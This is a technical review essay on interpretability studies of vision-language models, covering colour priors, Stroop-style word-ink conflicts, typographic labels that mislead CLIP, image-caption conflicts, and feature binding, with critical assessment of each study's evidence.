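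The low rate for the last position also depends on the choice of layer. The researchers' examples for LLaVA-1.5-7B use layer 12, but in the duck-rabbit experiments the scores for the two animals rose sharply only from about layer 20. At layer 12 the last position may not have collected much colour information yet, so replacing it changes little. At the final layer, replacing it would be enough to reproduce the first word of the answer for the yellow banana. This also explains how Golovanevsky and colleagues could switch most answers by steering at the last position alone. Their vector changed what the later layers took from the picture, whereas the patch left the blue visual tokens available to those layers.

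Patching the visual tokens alone flipped 51–84% of the answers, and patching the text tokens alone flipped at most 2%. So at this depth, the models still take the colour mainly from the visual tokens. Qwen2-VL-7B is a partial exception. Patching its visual tokens produced 57 flips, compared with 82 for the full sequence, probably because some of the colour information had already moved to the text positions. In the three largest models, patching the visual tokens had as large an effect as patching the full sequence.

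None of this shows whether the blue banana's own tokens contained any yellow, because the yellow came from the other picture. To find out, one would have to remove a yellow direction from the blue banana's tokens and check whether the score for "yellow" fell.

### Steering towards the colour in the picture

If models represent the right colour but don't always use it, strengthening that representation should help. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried this on three models. Their linear method takes the average difference between activations on repainted and ordinary pictures and adds it at every position. Their other method uses an SAE trained on the language model's activations. It raises the 50 features most characteristic of repainted pictures and lowers the 50 "prior features", the paper's name for those most characteristic of ordinary pictures. The table shows accuracy on 293 pictures not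 used to compute the directions, and how many answers got better or worse.

| Model | Unsteered | Linear | Better / worse | SAE | Better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0% | 87.4% | 6 / 2 | 88.1% | 6 / 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6% | 87.0% | 16 / 6 | 87.4% | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4% | 91.8% | 11 / 1 | 90.4% | 8 / 2 |

The largest gain was 3.8 points, or a net 11 of the 293 pictures, since 14 answers improved and three got worse. The table gives each model's best result from five layers, and the researchers also tried several strengths. If they chose the best setting using the same pictures, some of the gain is due to chance.

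The SAE's prior features are defined much more loosely than the yellow features this question needs. A feature qualifies if it is more active on ordinary pictures than on repainted ones, averaged over all objects, so it could be a feature for yellow, for brown, or for pictures that look natural. The method also averages the activations over all positions before passing them to the SAE, so it can't show which features are active on a given patch. And because it selects features by a difference in activity, they may be silent on repainted pictures or only somewhat less active.

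### Where the yellow could come from

The ten-model study always names the object in the question, so "What color is the banana?" can give "yellow" a high logit without any help from the picture. Two high logits at the last position may therefore mean only that the picture supplies blue and the word "banana" supplies yellow. The simplest control would be to ask the same question with a blank picture. If "yellow" scored as high there as with the blue banana, there would be no reason to look for yellow in the visual tokens.

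The study by Ortu and colleagues supports this division of labour. They showed LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma3-12B pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete sentences like "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, that fell to 17%, and "sun" got 26%. In the later layers, the attention blocks tended to favour the word that fits the picture, while the feed-forward blocks, which work on each position separately, tended to favour the word the model had learned to expect.

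LLaVA-NeXT preferred the learned word in 27% of the scenes. Changing how strongly 40 selected attention heads attended to the picture or the text raised that share to as much as 74% or lowered it to 16%. The researchers obtained similar results on Visual CounterFact. When they instead zeroed the patches that the picture-favouring heads attended to most, the model preferred the learned word in up to about 80% of cases. So the learned answer doesn't seem to depend on those patches, though others, such as the ones that show the wolf, might still give it some support.

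### Looking for yellow in the vision encoder

Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, came closest to looking for the yellow itself. They asked whether a vision encoder's activations reveal an object's usual colour when the picture has no colour. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with one typical colour, converted them to greyscale, and evened out the brightness so that pale objects would not stand out from dark ones. Then they averaged each picture's patch tokens and trained a linear probe to predict one of ten colours from the average.

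The probe was tested only on kinds of object it had not been trained on, so it could not rely on having memorised that bananas are yellow. It had to use something that grey bananas share with, for example, grey lemons and daffodils. It was right 40–44% of the time in all five encoders, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. The best result came from DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions, so the effect doesn't require training on language.

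Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Visual CounterFact, again in greyscale. The probes predicted the expected colour about as well from the repainted objects as from the originals, but could not recover the colour of the paint. This shows that the greyscale conversion works, but it also means that the rival colour was missing from the test. Because a blue banana appears grey in these images, the experiment can't show whether the features for blue and yellow would be active together.

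The probe's "yellow" direction may also be completely different from the one that responds to yellow paint, because the researchers trained a new probe for greyscale pictures. Many yellow things are fruits or flowers, so a direction for smooth, fruit-like shapes would predict "yellow" better than chance. A stronger test would train the probe on coloured objects with no typical colour, such as cups and balloons, and apply it unchanged to the grey banana.

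The models' answers suggest that expected colours can come from recognising the object. Chen and colleagues asked three models "What color is the object in this image?" about the greyscale pictures, without naming the object. The models answered "gray" for only 15–23% of the objects. Some of the other answers presumably gave the usual colour, though a general bias against answering "gray" could also lower the figure. When the visible colour is as strong as on a repainted banana, the models usually report that colour.

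To test for joint activation, one would first find features that respond to yellow on objects with no expected colour. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) isolates features for red in a similar way, by subtracting their activity when red is absent from that when it is present. One would then measure the yellow features on the patches inside a blue banana and inside a strawberry painted the same blue, leaving out patches at the edge, where some of the original yellow might remain. If the features were more active on the banana than on both the strawberry and a blue cup of similar shape, the expected colour would be the likely cause. A blue feature would also have to be active on the same patches, which should be easy to confirm.

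Running the test in both the vision encoder and the language model would show where the yellow feature arises. If it appeared only in the language model, that model would be adding its knowledge of bananas to visual tokens that encoded blue. Removing the yellow direction from those tokens would show whether it contributes to wrong answers. Suitable pictures already exist, but none of these studies measured a yellow feature on a blue banana.

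## The word RED printed in green

A picture of a blue banana contains only the blue, but a picture in the Stroop task, published in 1935, contains both conflicting colours. People see a colour word printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink. They are slower and make more mistakes on these incongruent items than on congruent ones, where the word and the ink agree. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 models on the Stroop task and six related ones. They found the same gap in accuracy, though it was smaller in larger models. Size doesn't remove the difficulty altogether. According to heise online's *Stroop effect*, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and other commercial models made many more errors as the number of words in the picture increased.

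This task is a good test of joint activation because both colours can be read directly from the image. They also come from the same strokes, so a model can't separate them by representing them in different regions of the image, as LLaVA seems to do with the duck and the rabbit. Whether the two colours compete depends on whether the model has features that respond to both a colour and its written name.

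### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

The idea that a vision model might have such features goes back to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which found many single units in the vision encoders of early CLIP models that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One unit fires for the colour yellow and for pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Another, in OpenAI's summary of the work, responds to a spider, to the text "spider" and to the comic character Spider-Man. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later reported similar units inside a language model trained only on text and then given images. Changing their activity could remove a concept from the model's caption.

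Such units suggested an easy way to fool CLIP. Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, and CLIP then gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. They also tried several labels, each on 1,000 photographs. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that "trash" led CLIP to classify 95.4% of the pictures as waste containers, while "$$$" led it to classify 36.4% as piggy banks. Neither label changed more than 8% of the pixels. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) found that misleading labels in photographs of real scenes also shift the predictions of more recent models.

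The label could lower the meerkat's probability without erasing the meerkat, because these probabilities have to add up to one, like those of the logit lens. A gap of 95.5% to 0.2% corresponds to a difference of about 6 between the two raw scores, and adding 6 to the iPod's score would produce it without lowering the meerkat's.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote a wrong label at a random place on photographs of 100 kinds of object. They then trained linear probes to identify either the object or the written label from CLIP's class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole picture. Information about the object built up gradually over the layers. The label could hardly be read in the early layers, but its probe improved abruptly in the second half of the network and was over 99% accurate at the last layer in every model they tested.

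They then removed a small set of attention heads, at most 10.1% of the total, that bring the written word into the class token. Accuracy rose by up to 22 points on the labelled photographs and fell by less than one point on ordinary photographs. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a separate sparse dictionary for each head and found that a head's features respond either mostly to writing or mostly to objects. Directing the attention of the writing heads away from the patches also restored much of the lost accuracy.

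The word and the object reach the class token by partly separate routes. The label usually determines the prediction, but the information about the object survives. This is good evidence that one vector can carry both. The two properties are compatible, though, since a meerkat can have "iPod" written on it. LLaVA also passes only the 576 patch tokens to its language model, not the class token.

### The ink colour is available even when the answer is wrong

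Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on the Stroop task in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*. They printed ten colour words in each of ten inks, giving 10 pictures where the word and ink matched and 90 where they conflicted, and had CLIP choose the best match for each picture from ten sentences. When the sentences had the form "The text says red", CLIP picked the right word for 88 of the 90 conflicting pictures. When they had the form "The text is written in red color", it picked the right ink for only 18 of the 90.

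This result gives little evidence about whether CLIP represents the ink, as one of their controls shows. They printed the made-up word "zarp" in all ten inks and added it to the list of possible colours. CLIP chose "zarp" every time. No colour feature could explain that, so CLIP seems to choose whichever sentence contains the word printed in the picture. When they printed a scrambled word such as GRIV and listed only real colours, CLIP named the ink about 78% of the time.

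Teker and colleagues attribute CLIP's preference to the geometry of its image vectors. They computed a typical vector for each word and each ink, subtracted one from a picture's vector and added another, and checked whether the result matched the new description better than the old one. This worked for all 90 pairs of words but only 33 of the 90 pairs of inks. The word vectors were also about twice as long (6.36 against 2.99 on average) and differed more from one another.

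These lengths can't be right as described, because according to the appendix every image vector was first scaled to length one, and an average of such vectors can't be longer than one. Also according to the appendix, the typical vectors came only from congruent pictures, in which the word RED is always red, so word and ink couldn't be told apart. The main text instead describes using all pictures with a given word or ink, which would avoid this problem. The finding that words are easier to steer than inks may well hold, but the numbers need checking before anyone relies on them.

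Models that write text give more informative answers. Teker and colleagues asked six of them "What color is the word in this image?" On 31.1% of the incongruent pictures, BLIP-2 named both colours, with answers such as "The word BLUE is written in red". Models hardly ever name both animals when shown the duck-rabbit, but here naming both colours is simply a correct description of the picture.

Qwen2-VL's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. It named the ink colour correctly for 97% of the pictures when asked for "the color of the letters in this picture", but for only 24% when the instruction began "Ink color only". So for at least 73% of the pictures, it was right with one wording and wrong with the other. Neither wording reveals the colour, so the vision encoder must have supplied it both times. This model's Stroop errors are usually failures to use the ink colour rather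 than to represent it. Veikherman and colleagues found the same for other wrong answers about colour.

### Features for red ink and for the word RED

None of this shows whether the word and the ink activate the same features. Xiaoyang Hu looked for shared features in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, using a version of the Stroop task with two coloured words in each picture. The model has to name the ink colour of the first word and then that of the second. Hu used six colours, and the two words in a picture never had a colour in common, whether as ink or spelling. When neither word matches its ink, the picture therefore involves four different colours, such as RED in green beside BLUE in pink.

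Hu tested whether one conflict prepares a model for the next, as it does in people. Of 13 models from the Gemma, InternVL, Molmo and Qwen families, 12 gave the correct second colour a higher average probability after an incongruent first word than after a congruent one. If there were no real effect and the models were independent, at least 12 of 13 would go this way about once in 600 times. The exception was Qwen2.5 VL 72B, which made no errors in any condition. Hu points out that the first answer may simply show the model what the task is. Answering "green" to RED in green ink is correct only if the task is to name the ink, whereas answering "red" to RED in red ink would also be correct if the task were to read the word.

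To find the features, Hu used InternVL 3.5 4B, whose language model is a version of Qwen 3 4B. Transcoders already existed for Qwen 3 4B. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few features from a large set, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activation it is given.

Let c₁ be the ink of the first word, t₁ the word itself, and A the average feature activity over all pictures that meet a condition. The second word never involves red. Hu then computed two differences:

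red ink = A(c₁ = red, t₁ ≠ RED) − A(c₁ ≠ red, t₁ ≠ RED)

word RED = A(c₁ ≠ red, t₁ = RED) − A(c₁ ≠ red, t₁ ≠ RED)

A feature with a high value in the top line is more active when the first word is printed in red but names another colour. A feature with a high value in the bottom line is more active when the first word is RED but is printed in another colour. Hu grouped features that tend to be active on the same tokens into what the paper calls supernodes.

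| | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Red ink | 8–11 | 19–33 |
| The word RED | 3–15 | 19–33 |

The groups of features for the ink and the word partially overlap in both the early and late layers, but Hu gives no percentage. The word group has more features than the ink group in the early layers and fewer in the late layers. Hu compares this to people, for whom reading is more automatic than naming a colour. A simpler explanation for the late layers is that the model is preparing to write the name of the ink colour. Running the same pictures with an instruction to read the words would show whether the late-layer difference reverses.

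### What a shared feature stands for

A feature that responds to both red ink and the word RED can't stand for the look of red, since the word RED in green ink contains no red. It stands for something more like the idea of red. Suppose that the model has a feature of this kind for each colour, as well as features that respond only to an ink or only to a word. One would then expect this pattern:

| Feature | RED printed in green | GREEN printed in red |
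|---|---|---|
| Red (shared) | active | active |
| Green (shared) | active | active |
| Red ink only | – | active |
| Green ink only | active | – |
| Word RED only | active | – |
| Word GREEN only | – | active |

Both shared features are active on both pictures, and neither picture has been misread. The ink is not red and green at once. One colour is what the letters mean and the other is what they look like. If these features were the only ones, though, the model couldn't distinguish the two pictures, and it could only guess which colour to name. It needs the other four, or some equivalent, to keep track of where each colour came from. (Assigning two colours to two different objects poses a similar problem.)

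Joint activation would therefore be harmless and even useful for the Stroop task. It would still be relevant to the duck-rabbit, because it would show that features for incompatible colours don't automatically suppress each other when the same printed letters activate both.

Hu's results make this pattern likely but don't demonstrate it, because the paper reports the features for red and never measures the features for two rival colours on the same picture. Averages can't replace that measurement. If the shared red feature had an activity of 4 and the green one 0 on half of the pictures with RED in green, and the reverse on the other half, both features would average 2, well above their usual level, without ever being active together.

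The overlap could also be partly an artefact. In both of Hu's differences, the first word is always incongruent in the first group of pictures. The comparison group contains 260 of the possible combinations for each arrangement of the words, and the first word is congruent in 80 of them. A feature that responds to any mismatch between word and ink would therefore show up in both differences and look like a shared feature for red. This probably isn't the main explanation, because Hu found that the texts that most activate the colour and word features largely mention the relevant colour.

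The choice of transcoders is a bigger worry. They came from the text-only version of Qwen 3 4B, and InternVL's training changed that model's weights. A set of features learned from text would naturally include one for the idea of red, but it might have none for the appearance of red ink. The visible colour would then have to be expressed through features that also respond to the word, making the overlap look larger than it is. Transcoders trained on InternVL's own activations, with inputs that include pictures, would be a fairer test.

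The missing measurement wouldn't take much work, because Hu's pictures already include RED in green. One could record the shared red and green features on each visual token of such a picture, then do the same for a picture of RED in grey ink and one of a meaningless word in green. If the red feature were as active in green ink as in grey, and the green feature as active on RED as on the meaningless word, the two colours would be represented together without interfering. If either were less active, there would be some suppression. The early layers would be the best place to measure this, because features there are less likely to reflect the answer the model is about to give.

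### Removing the features that respond to conflict

Hu did test the causal role of another group of features, in layers 24 and 25, which are more active when the first word is incongruent as well as the second. Unlike the colour features, they are active in many contexts and have no clear interpretation. Hu set them to zero and counted the errors on the second word. The percentages are from the paper, and the counts are calculated from them and the number of pictures in each condition.

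| First word | Second word | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | Incongruent | 17.5% (21 of 120) | 59.2% (71 of 120) |
| Incongruent | Incongruent | 2.5% (9 of 360) | 20.8% (75 of 360) |

Errors hardly increased when the second word was congruent. When it was incongruent, Hu reports that errors rose 3.38-fold after a congruent first word and 8.33-fold after an incongruent one. In percentage points, however, the increase was smaller after an incongruent first word (18 points, against 42). The 8.33-fold ratio is large because the error rate was low to begin with.

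These features may help the model to favour the ink over the word, or removing them may damage its grasp of the task in general. General damage would also spare the pictures where the word matches the ink, because the model gets those right whether it reads the word or names its colour. After the removal, the model sometimes wrote "ink" in place of the second colour, which it had never done before, and this suggests general damage. Removing other features that are equally active in many contexts would help to tell the two explanations apart.

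A Stroop error normally means naming the written word instead of the ink colour. If Hu counted errors this way, the removal changed the model's answer from the ink colour to the word on at least 50 of the 120 pictures in the top row. The pictures did not change, so on those pictures the model had access to both colours, whichever one it named.

### A picture of a dog with the caption "cat"

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) studied a related conflict, with the conflicting word in a separate caption instead of in the picture. They gave four models a photograph, for example of a dog, with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked either what was in the image or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to give the image's answer even when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL did well on both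 questions with photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, but on the CIFAR datasets it usually gave the caption's answer when asked about the image.

Hua and colleagues tested whether the losing source disappears by training one linear probe to recover the object in the photograph and another to recover the object in the caption. On Pascal VOC, both probes were highly accurate after the early layers in all four models, whichever source the question asked about. Further probes detected whether the photograph and the caption agreed, with close to 100% accuracy in the last layers. The models therefore represent both objects and the fact that they differ.

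Hua and colleagues suggest that a model's answer depends on whether the photograph or the caption is more prominent in its activations. They sorted the activations into as many clusters as there were classes, and measured how well the clusters matched the objects in the photographs and how well they matched those in the captions. The difference between the two scores had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy. But the correlation is weak evidence about what causes the model's choice, because they took the activations from the last layer, just before the model outputs its answer. Activations there should cluster by answer, so a model that answers with the caption's object will also have clusters that match the captions.

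Their interventions on attention heads are more informative. In Qwen2.5-VL they found a head that favours the photograph, one that favours the caption, and a "router head" that favours whichever source the question is about. They multiplied each head's output by ten, one head at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Pascal VOC, asked about image | Pascal VOC, asked about caption | CIFAR-10, asked about image | CIFAR-10, asked about caption |
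|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.7 | 86.0 | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| Router head × 10 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 44.5 | 98.1 |
| Image head × 10 | 96.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 90.5 |
| Caption head × 10 | 73.5 | 96.3 | 24.8 | 99.3 |

Amplifying a single head to ten times its normal output can move up to 31% of the answers away from the source that the question asks about, without any change to the photograph or caption. These heads may matter less at their normal strength. Even with the best of the three, Qwen2.5-VL answered fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 questions about the image correctly, so other parts of the model must contribute to its preference for the caption.

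The probes also don't show whether the dog in the photograph and the cat in the caption activate the same kind of features. Hua and colleagues trained a separate probe for each source, and each probe may have found directions that the other source doesn't use. If a probe trained on photographs could also identify the caption's object, "dog" and "cat" would both be present as competing values of one shared set of features, as red and green would be in the Stroop task. If it couldn't, the model would represent the image and the caption separately, and the two animals wouldn't compete until the model had to produce a word.

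## A red square beside a green circle

As with the word RED in green ink, a model that sees a red square beside a green circle has to represent where each colour belongs, as well as that both colours are present. Any system that represents colours and shapes separately faces this problem, which is known as the binding problem.

### Two scenes with the same sum

Suppose a model has one feature for each colour and each shape, and represents a scene by adding up the features of everything in it. If the four numbers stand for red, green, square and circle, then

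red square + green circle = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

green square + red circle = (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

The two scenes get the same vector, so no later layer can tell them apart. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a red apple and a green pear, and trace the point to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. They use an older name for the problem, the "superposition catastrophe", but it doesn't depend on superposition in the sense of storing more features than a layer has dimensions. The sum is ambiguous even though the four features above are at right angles.

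This code is compositional because it builds each object from shared features. A conjunctive code instead has a separate feature for every combination. If the four numbers stand for red square, red circle, green square and green circle, the first scene is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 1, 1, 0), so there is no ambiguity.

A conjunctive code needs more features than a compositional one. Eight colours and eight shapes take 64 features rather than 16, and with two sizes and two materials as well, the numbers are 256 and 20. The greater disadvantage is that a red square and a red circle share no features in a purely conjunctive code, so whatever the model learns about one red object, it has to learn again for the next. Greff and colleagues add that such features lack a common format, which makes it hard to compare two objects by colour or shape.

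Giving each object its own vector also avoids the ambiguity, while keeping the shared features. Greff and colleagues call these vectors slots, and one kind of slot is tied to a place in the picture. The patch tokens of a vision encoder work roughly like this. If the square is on the left, the left tokens hold (1, 0, 1, 0) and the right tokens hold (0, 1, 0, 1), and swapping the colours changes both. The ambiguity returns only when the tokens are added together, which happens in an average over patches and can happen in an attention head that collects information from many patches.

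### Searching for a green L

Lewis and colleagues examined in 2022 whether CLIP binds concepts, but *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first broad demonstration of binding failures in vision-language models that write text. Campbell and colleagues borrowed their main test from psychology. People who have to judge a crowded display quickly sometimes report a red square although the display contains only a green square and a red circle. Psychologists call this an illusory conjunction.

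Campbell and colleagues had GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 search for one object among 4 to 50 others. In the easy condition, the target was a green circle among red circles, so any green in the picture meant the target was present. All four models were perfect regardless of the number of circles. In the hard condition, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Green objects and Ls were in the picture whether or not the target was, so only the combination of colour and shape distinguished it. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. It also fell with more objects when the target was a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so the decline was not limited to letters, which are harder to recognise than circles.

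In another test the models had to list every object in a scene. Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which could lead a model to report a yellow X. The models made more errors on scenes with more triplets. But the error measure was the number of edits needed to correct the whole list, so it also counted missing objects and wrong shades. The trend is consistent with illusory conjunctions, but it doesn't show how many errors were of that kind.

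They also tested counting, which is weaker evidence about binding. The models did worst when all the objects had the same colour and shape. In a picture of identical red squares, no colour can be matched with the wrong shape, so the difficulty must be in telling one object from another. That may be related to binding but isn't the same problem.

GPT-4v and GPT-4o named features more accurately when a picture was split into several images. In a visual analogy task with 200 trials, GPT-4v named all the features correctly 85% of the time when every pair of objects was in one image, and 100% of the time when each pair had its own image. GPT-4o's accuracy at naming a single feature of a particular object rose from 86% to 94%. Separate images prevent mix-ups between pairs, but they also reduce clutter in general.

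More recent models have largely overcome the search problem. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested whether six model configurations could find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini 54%, when chance was 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time. GPT-5.5 wrote more reasoning tokens as the display grew, about five per added letter when the target was present, which resembles a person checking items one by one. Opus 4.8 typically wrote only about five tokens in all, so the task doesn't require long written reasoning.

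The weaker models' errors in Wick's test were almost all misses. A model that scores 50% with hardly any false alarms is answering "no" nearly every time. An illusory conjunction would instead produce a "yes" when the display has no red T. The misses could still come from a loss of binding information, since a model that can't distinguish the two kinds of display may default to "no". They could equally come from a model that defaults to "no" whenever a picture is crowded.

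Campbell and colleagues argue from behaviour of this kind that the models' internal code is compositional, because a conjunctive code would cause no interference between objects and so no binding errors. The inference is plausible but not conclusive. A conjunctive feature for red squares that also responds weakly to red circles would cause binding errors too. Settling the question requires looking at the activations.

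### Measuring the missing information

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding information as what a representation reveals about which combinations are in the scene. Let O be a list with one entry for every possible combination, such as red square, set to 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. Let Z be the representation. Then

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

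H(O) is the uncertainty about the list before seeing Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options.

Part of this information is just about which colours and shapes occur. To remove that part, Huang and colleagues subtract the information about the list of features, F:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

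Suppose a scene has two objects, one red and one green, and one is a square and the other a circle. Knowing F, the set of features present, leaves two equally likely scenes, a red square beside a green circle or a green square beside a red circle. Telling them apart takes one more bit of information. A pure sum of features contains all of F but not that bit.

Huang and colleagues' main test used much harder scenes. Each picture had 18 non-overlapping objects, combining six colours and six shapes drawn from eight of each. The full list of objects carries 39.9 bits, of which only 7.0 are about the features. The researchers trained probes on the vision encoder DINOv2-Large to predict whether each of the 64 possible colour-shape combinations was present, then tested the probes on sets of features that had not occurred in training. They compared the encoder's class token, which they call a summary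 token, with its full set of patch tokens.

| Tokens read | Type of probe | Share of all binding information | Share beyond the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A single summary vector thus yields less than half of the information, while the patch tokens together yield nearly all of it, as one would expect if the link between colour and shape depends mainly on keeping information from different locations separate. The probe on the patch tokens reads a weighted average of the patches. When the target object was present, the largest weight almost always fell on that object's patch. The probe can therefore succeed even if a patch on a red square holds only "red" and "square".

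The linear result matters to anyone who treats features as directions. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and a weighted sum of "red" and "square" doesn't show whether they belong to the same object. A quadratic probe can multiply one by the other. The 0.8% figure somewhat understates the linear result, though. Huang and colleagues subtracted the 5.4 bits of feature information that the stronger quadratic probe found, but the linear probe found only 2.6 bits. Subtracting 2.6 bits instead leaves 3.1 bits, or about 9% of what is missing once the features are known, which is small but not negligible.

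The comparison between summary and patch tokens covers only DINOv2, which isn't the encoder in LLaVA. Huang and colleagues tested CLIP on scenes with up to seven colours and seven shapes, but only using its summary token joined to the average of its patch tokens. The version with 336-pixel input, the size LLaVA-1.5 uses, yielded 56.4% of the information beyond the features, compared with 47.7% for the 224-pixel version. CLIP's patch tokens may well yield much more when read separately, as DINOv2's do.

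Huang and colleagues also prove that later layers can't add binding information, because each layer works only with what the previous layer passes on. If the patch tokens contain this information and the model still answers incorrectly, a later stage must have lost it or failed to use it, but their probes can't show which.

### Attention drawn to partial matches

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for where multimodal models lose the link between an object's features. They first examined how features are encoded, by showing Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of a single letter in 16 combinations of four colours and four shapes, each at 81 positions. For each combination, they averaged the tokens of the patch containing the letter, then correlated these averages with one another.

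In a compositional code, a red L should be somewhat similar to a red T and to a green L, but not to a green T. In a conjunctive code, it should be similar only to other red Ls. The observed similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and at 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The corresponding correlations were 0.83 and 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5, and 0.62 and 0.46 for Gemma 3.

The two ideal patterns resemble each other, which may explain why the conjunctive scores look high. The patterns correlate at 0.63 if sharing one property counts as a similarity of one half and each combination's similarity to itself is included. A purely compositional code would therefore get the same conjunctive score as Qwen. The result is good evidence that shared colour and shape features dominate, but it doesn't exclude a small conjunctive part, which might be enough to help with binding.

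Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, show that such colour features also affect the output. They computed a direction for each of six colours from pictures of single shapes, then moved each token's activity from the red direction to the blue one:

h' = h − (h·v_red) v_red + (h·v_red) v_blue

Qwen then described a photograph of a red rose as showing a blue one. The edit changed the colour without changing the flower, as one would expect from a compositional code. But it applies to every token, so Qwen would describe every red thing in a picture as blue. It therefore doesn't test how the model links a colour to one object among several.

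Haputhanthri and colleagues then measured where Qwen's attention goes during a search. Each picture had 50 letters: one target, about 33 distractors that shared either its colour or its shape, and about 16 that shared neither. Attention went mainly to the distractors that shared a property with the target.

A small calculation shows why a compositional code makes this likely. If an attention head's query is "green" plus "T" and each matching property scores one point, the green T scores 2, a green L or a red T scores 1, and a blue H scores 0. The attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, about 7.4, 2.7 and 1. The target gets more weight than any other single letter, but the 33 partial matches together get 79% of the attention and the target gets 7%. The head passes on a mixture with plenty of green and T, which would be much the same without a green T in the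 picture.

If the scores were four times as large, however, the target would get 62%. The compositional code creates the risk of a mix-up, but whether one happens depends on how sharply the model attends. Sharper attention may partly explain why newer models can do the task, though nobody has examined the attention of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 in this way.

Haputhanthri and colleagues say the attention pattern confirms that interference causes the errors, which slightly overstates the evidence. Attending to green things is also a sensible way to search for a green T, and people do something similar. Connecting the pattern with errors would require comparing attention on the trials the model got right and wrong.

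### Pointing at one object at a time

As a remedy, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen to go through the objects one by one, writing each object's coordinates and then its shape and colour, and to answer only at the end. For comparison, they trained another copy to answer directly. Both learned from 2,000 search pictures with at most one target, and both became nearly perfect on new pictures with one target. When the test pictures contained more targets, which should make the search easier, only the model that went through the objects one by one maintained its accuracy. After training, its attention had also shifted from the distractors to the target.

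In the counting task, the models trained on pictures with at most ten objects and were tested on pictures with 11 to 15. The pointing model did well, but the direct model's accuracy dropped to zero for larger counts. This comparison is less informative, because the direct model had never had to give an answer above ten and could have failed for that reason without mixing up any features.

Haputhanthri and colleagues also tested variants that replaced the coordinates with dots, or had the model describe each object before giving its coordinates. Neither worked as well as writing the coordinates immediately before the description. Listing the objects in order is therefore not enough, and Campbell and colleagues' models had already failed even when asked to describe every shape before answering. The coordinates seem to help the model attend to one place before it reads the colour and shape there.

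Haputhanthri and colleagues confirmed this link between coordinates and attention in Molmo-7B, which was trained to point. When they replaced its attention map for one object with another object's, the coordinates it wrote tended to follow the new map. The effect was strongest at layer 19. In Qwen, accuracy fell sharply when they blocked a few similar attention heads from attending to the image, but blocking randomly chosen heads had little effect.

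Models also have some means of binding without this training. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that vision-language models use spatial indices, which are internal markers for a place that don't depend on what is there. The model can connect "red" and "square" because both carry the marker for the same place. It also traced binding errors to failures of these indices. In both accounts, the colour and shape features can be correct while the information about place is wrong.

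With pointing, red and green both remain available in the picture's tokens throughout, and the model reads from a different part of the picture at each step, so it doesn't have to switch off either colour. However, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained the model on worked examples for each task, and they consider this impractical for visual reasoning in general.

### Do shared neurons cause the mix-ups?

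In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) argue instead that CLIP is bad at binding properties to objects because single neurons respond to several properties, which is superposition in the usual sense.

Researchers showed CLIP 500 simple pictures, each with one to five coloured shapes, and recorded the activations of 24,576 neurons. For each neuron, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each of 16 properties occurred in them. They divided each count by the total to get the neuron's affinity for that property. Some neurons clearly favoured more than one property. For example, neuron 563 in layer 16 responded to both circles and squares, even in pictures with a single object, but only weakly to a triangle.

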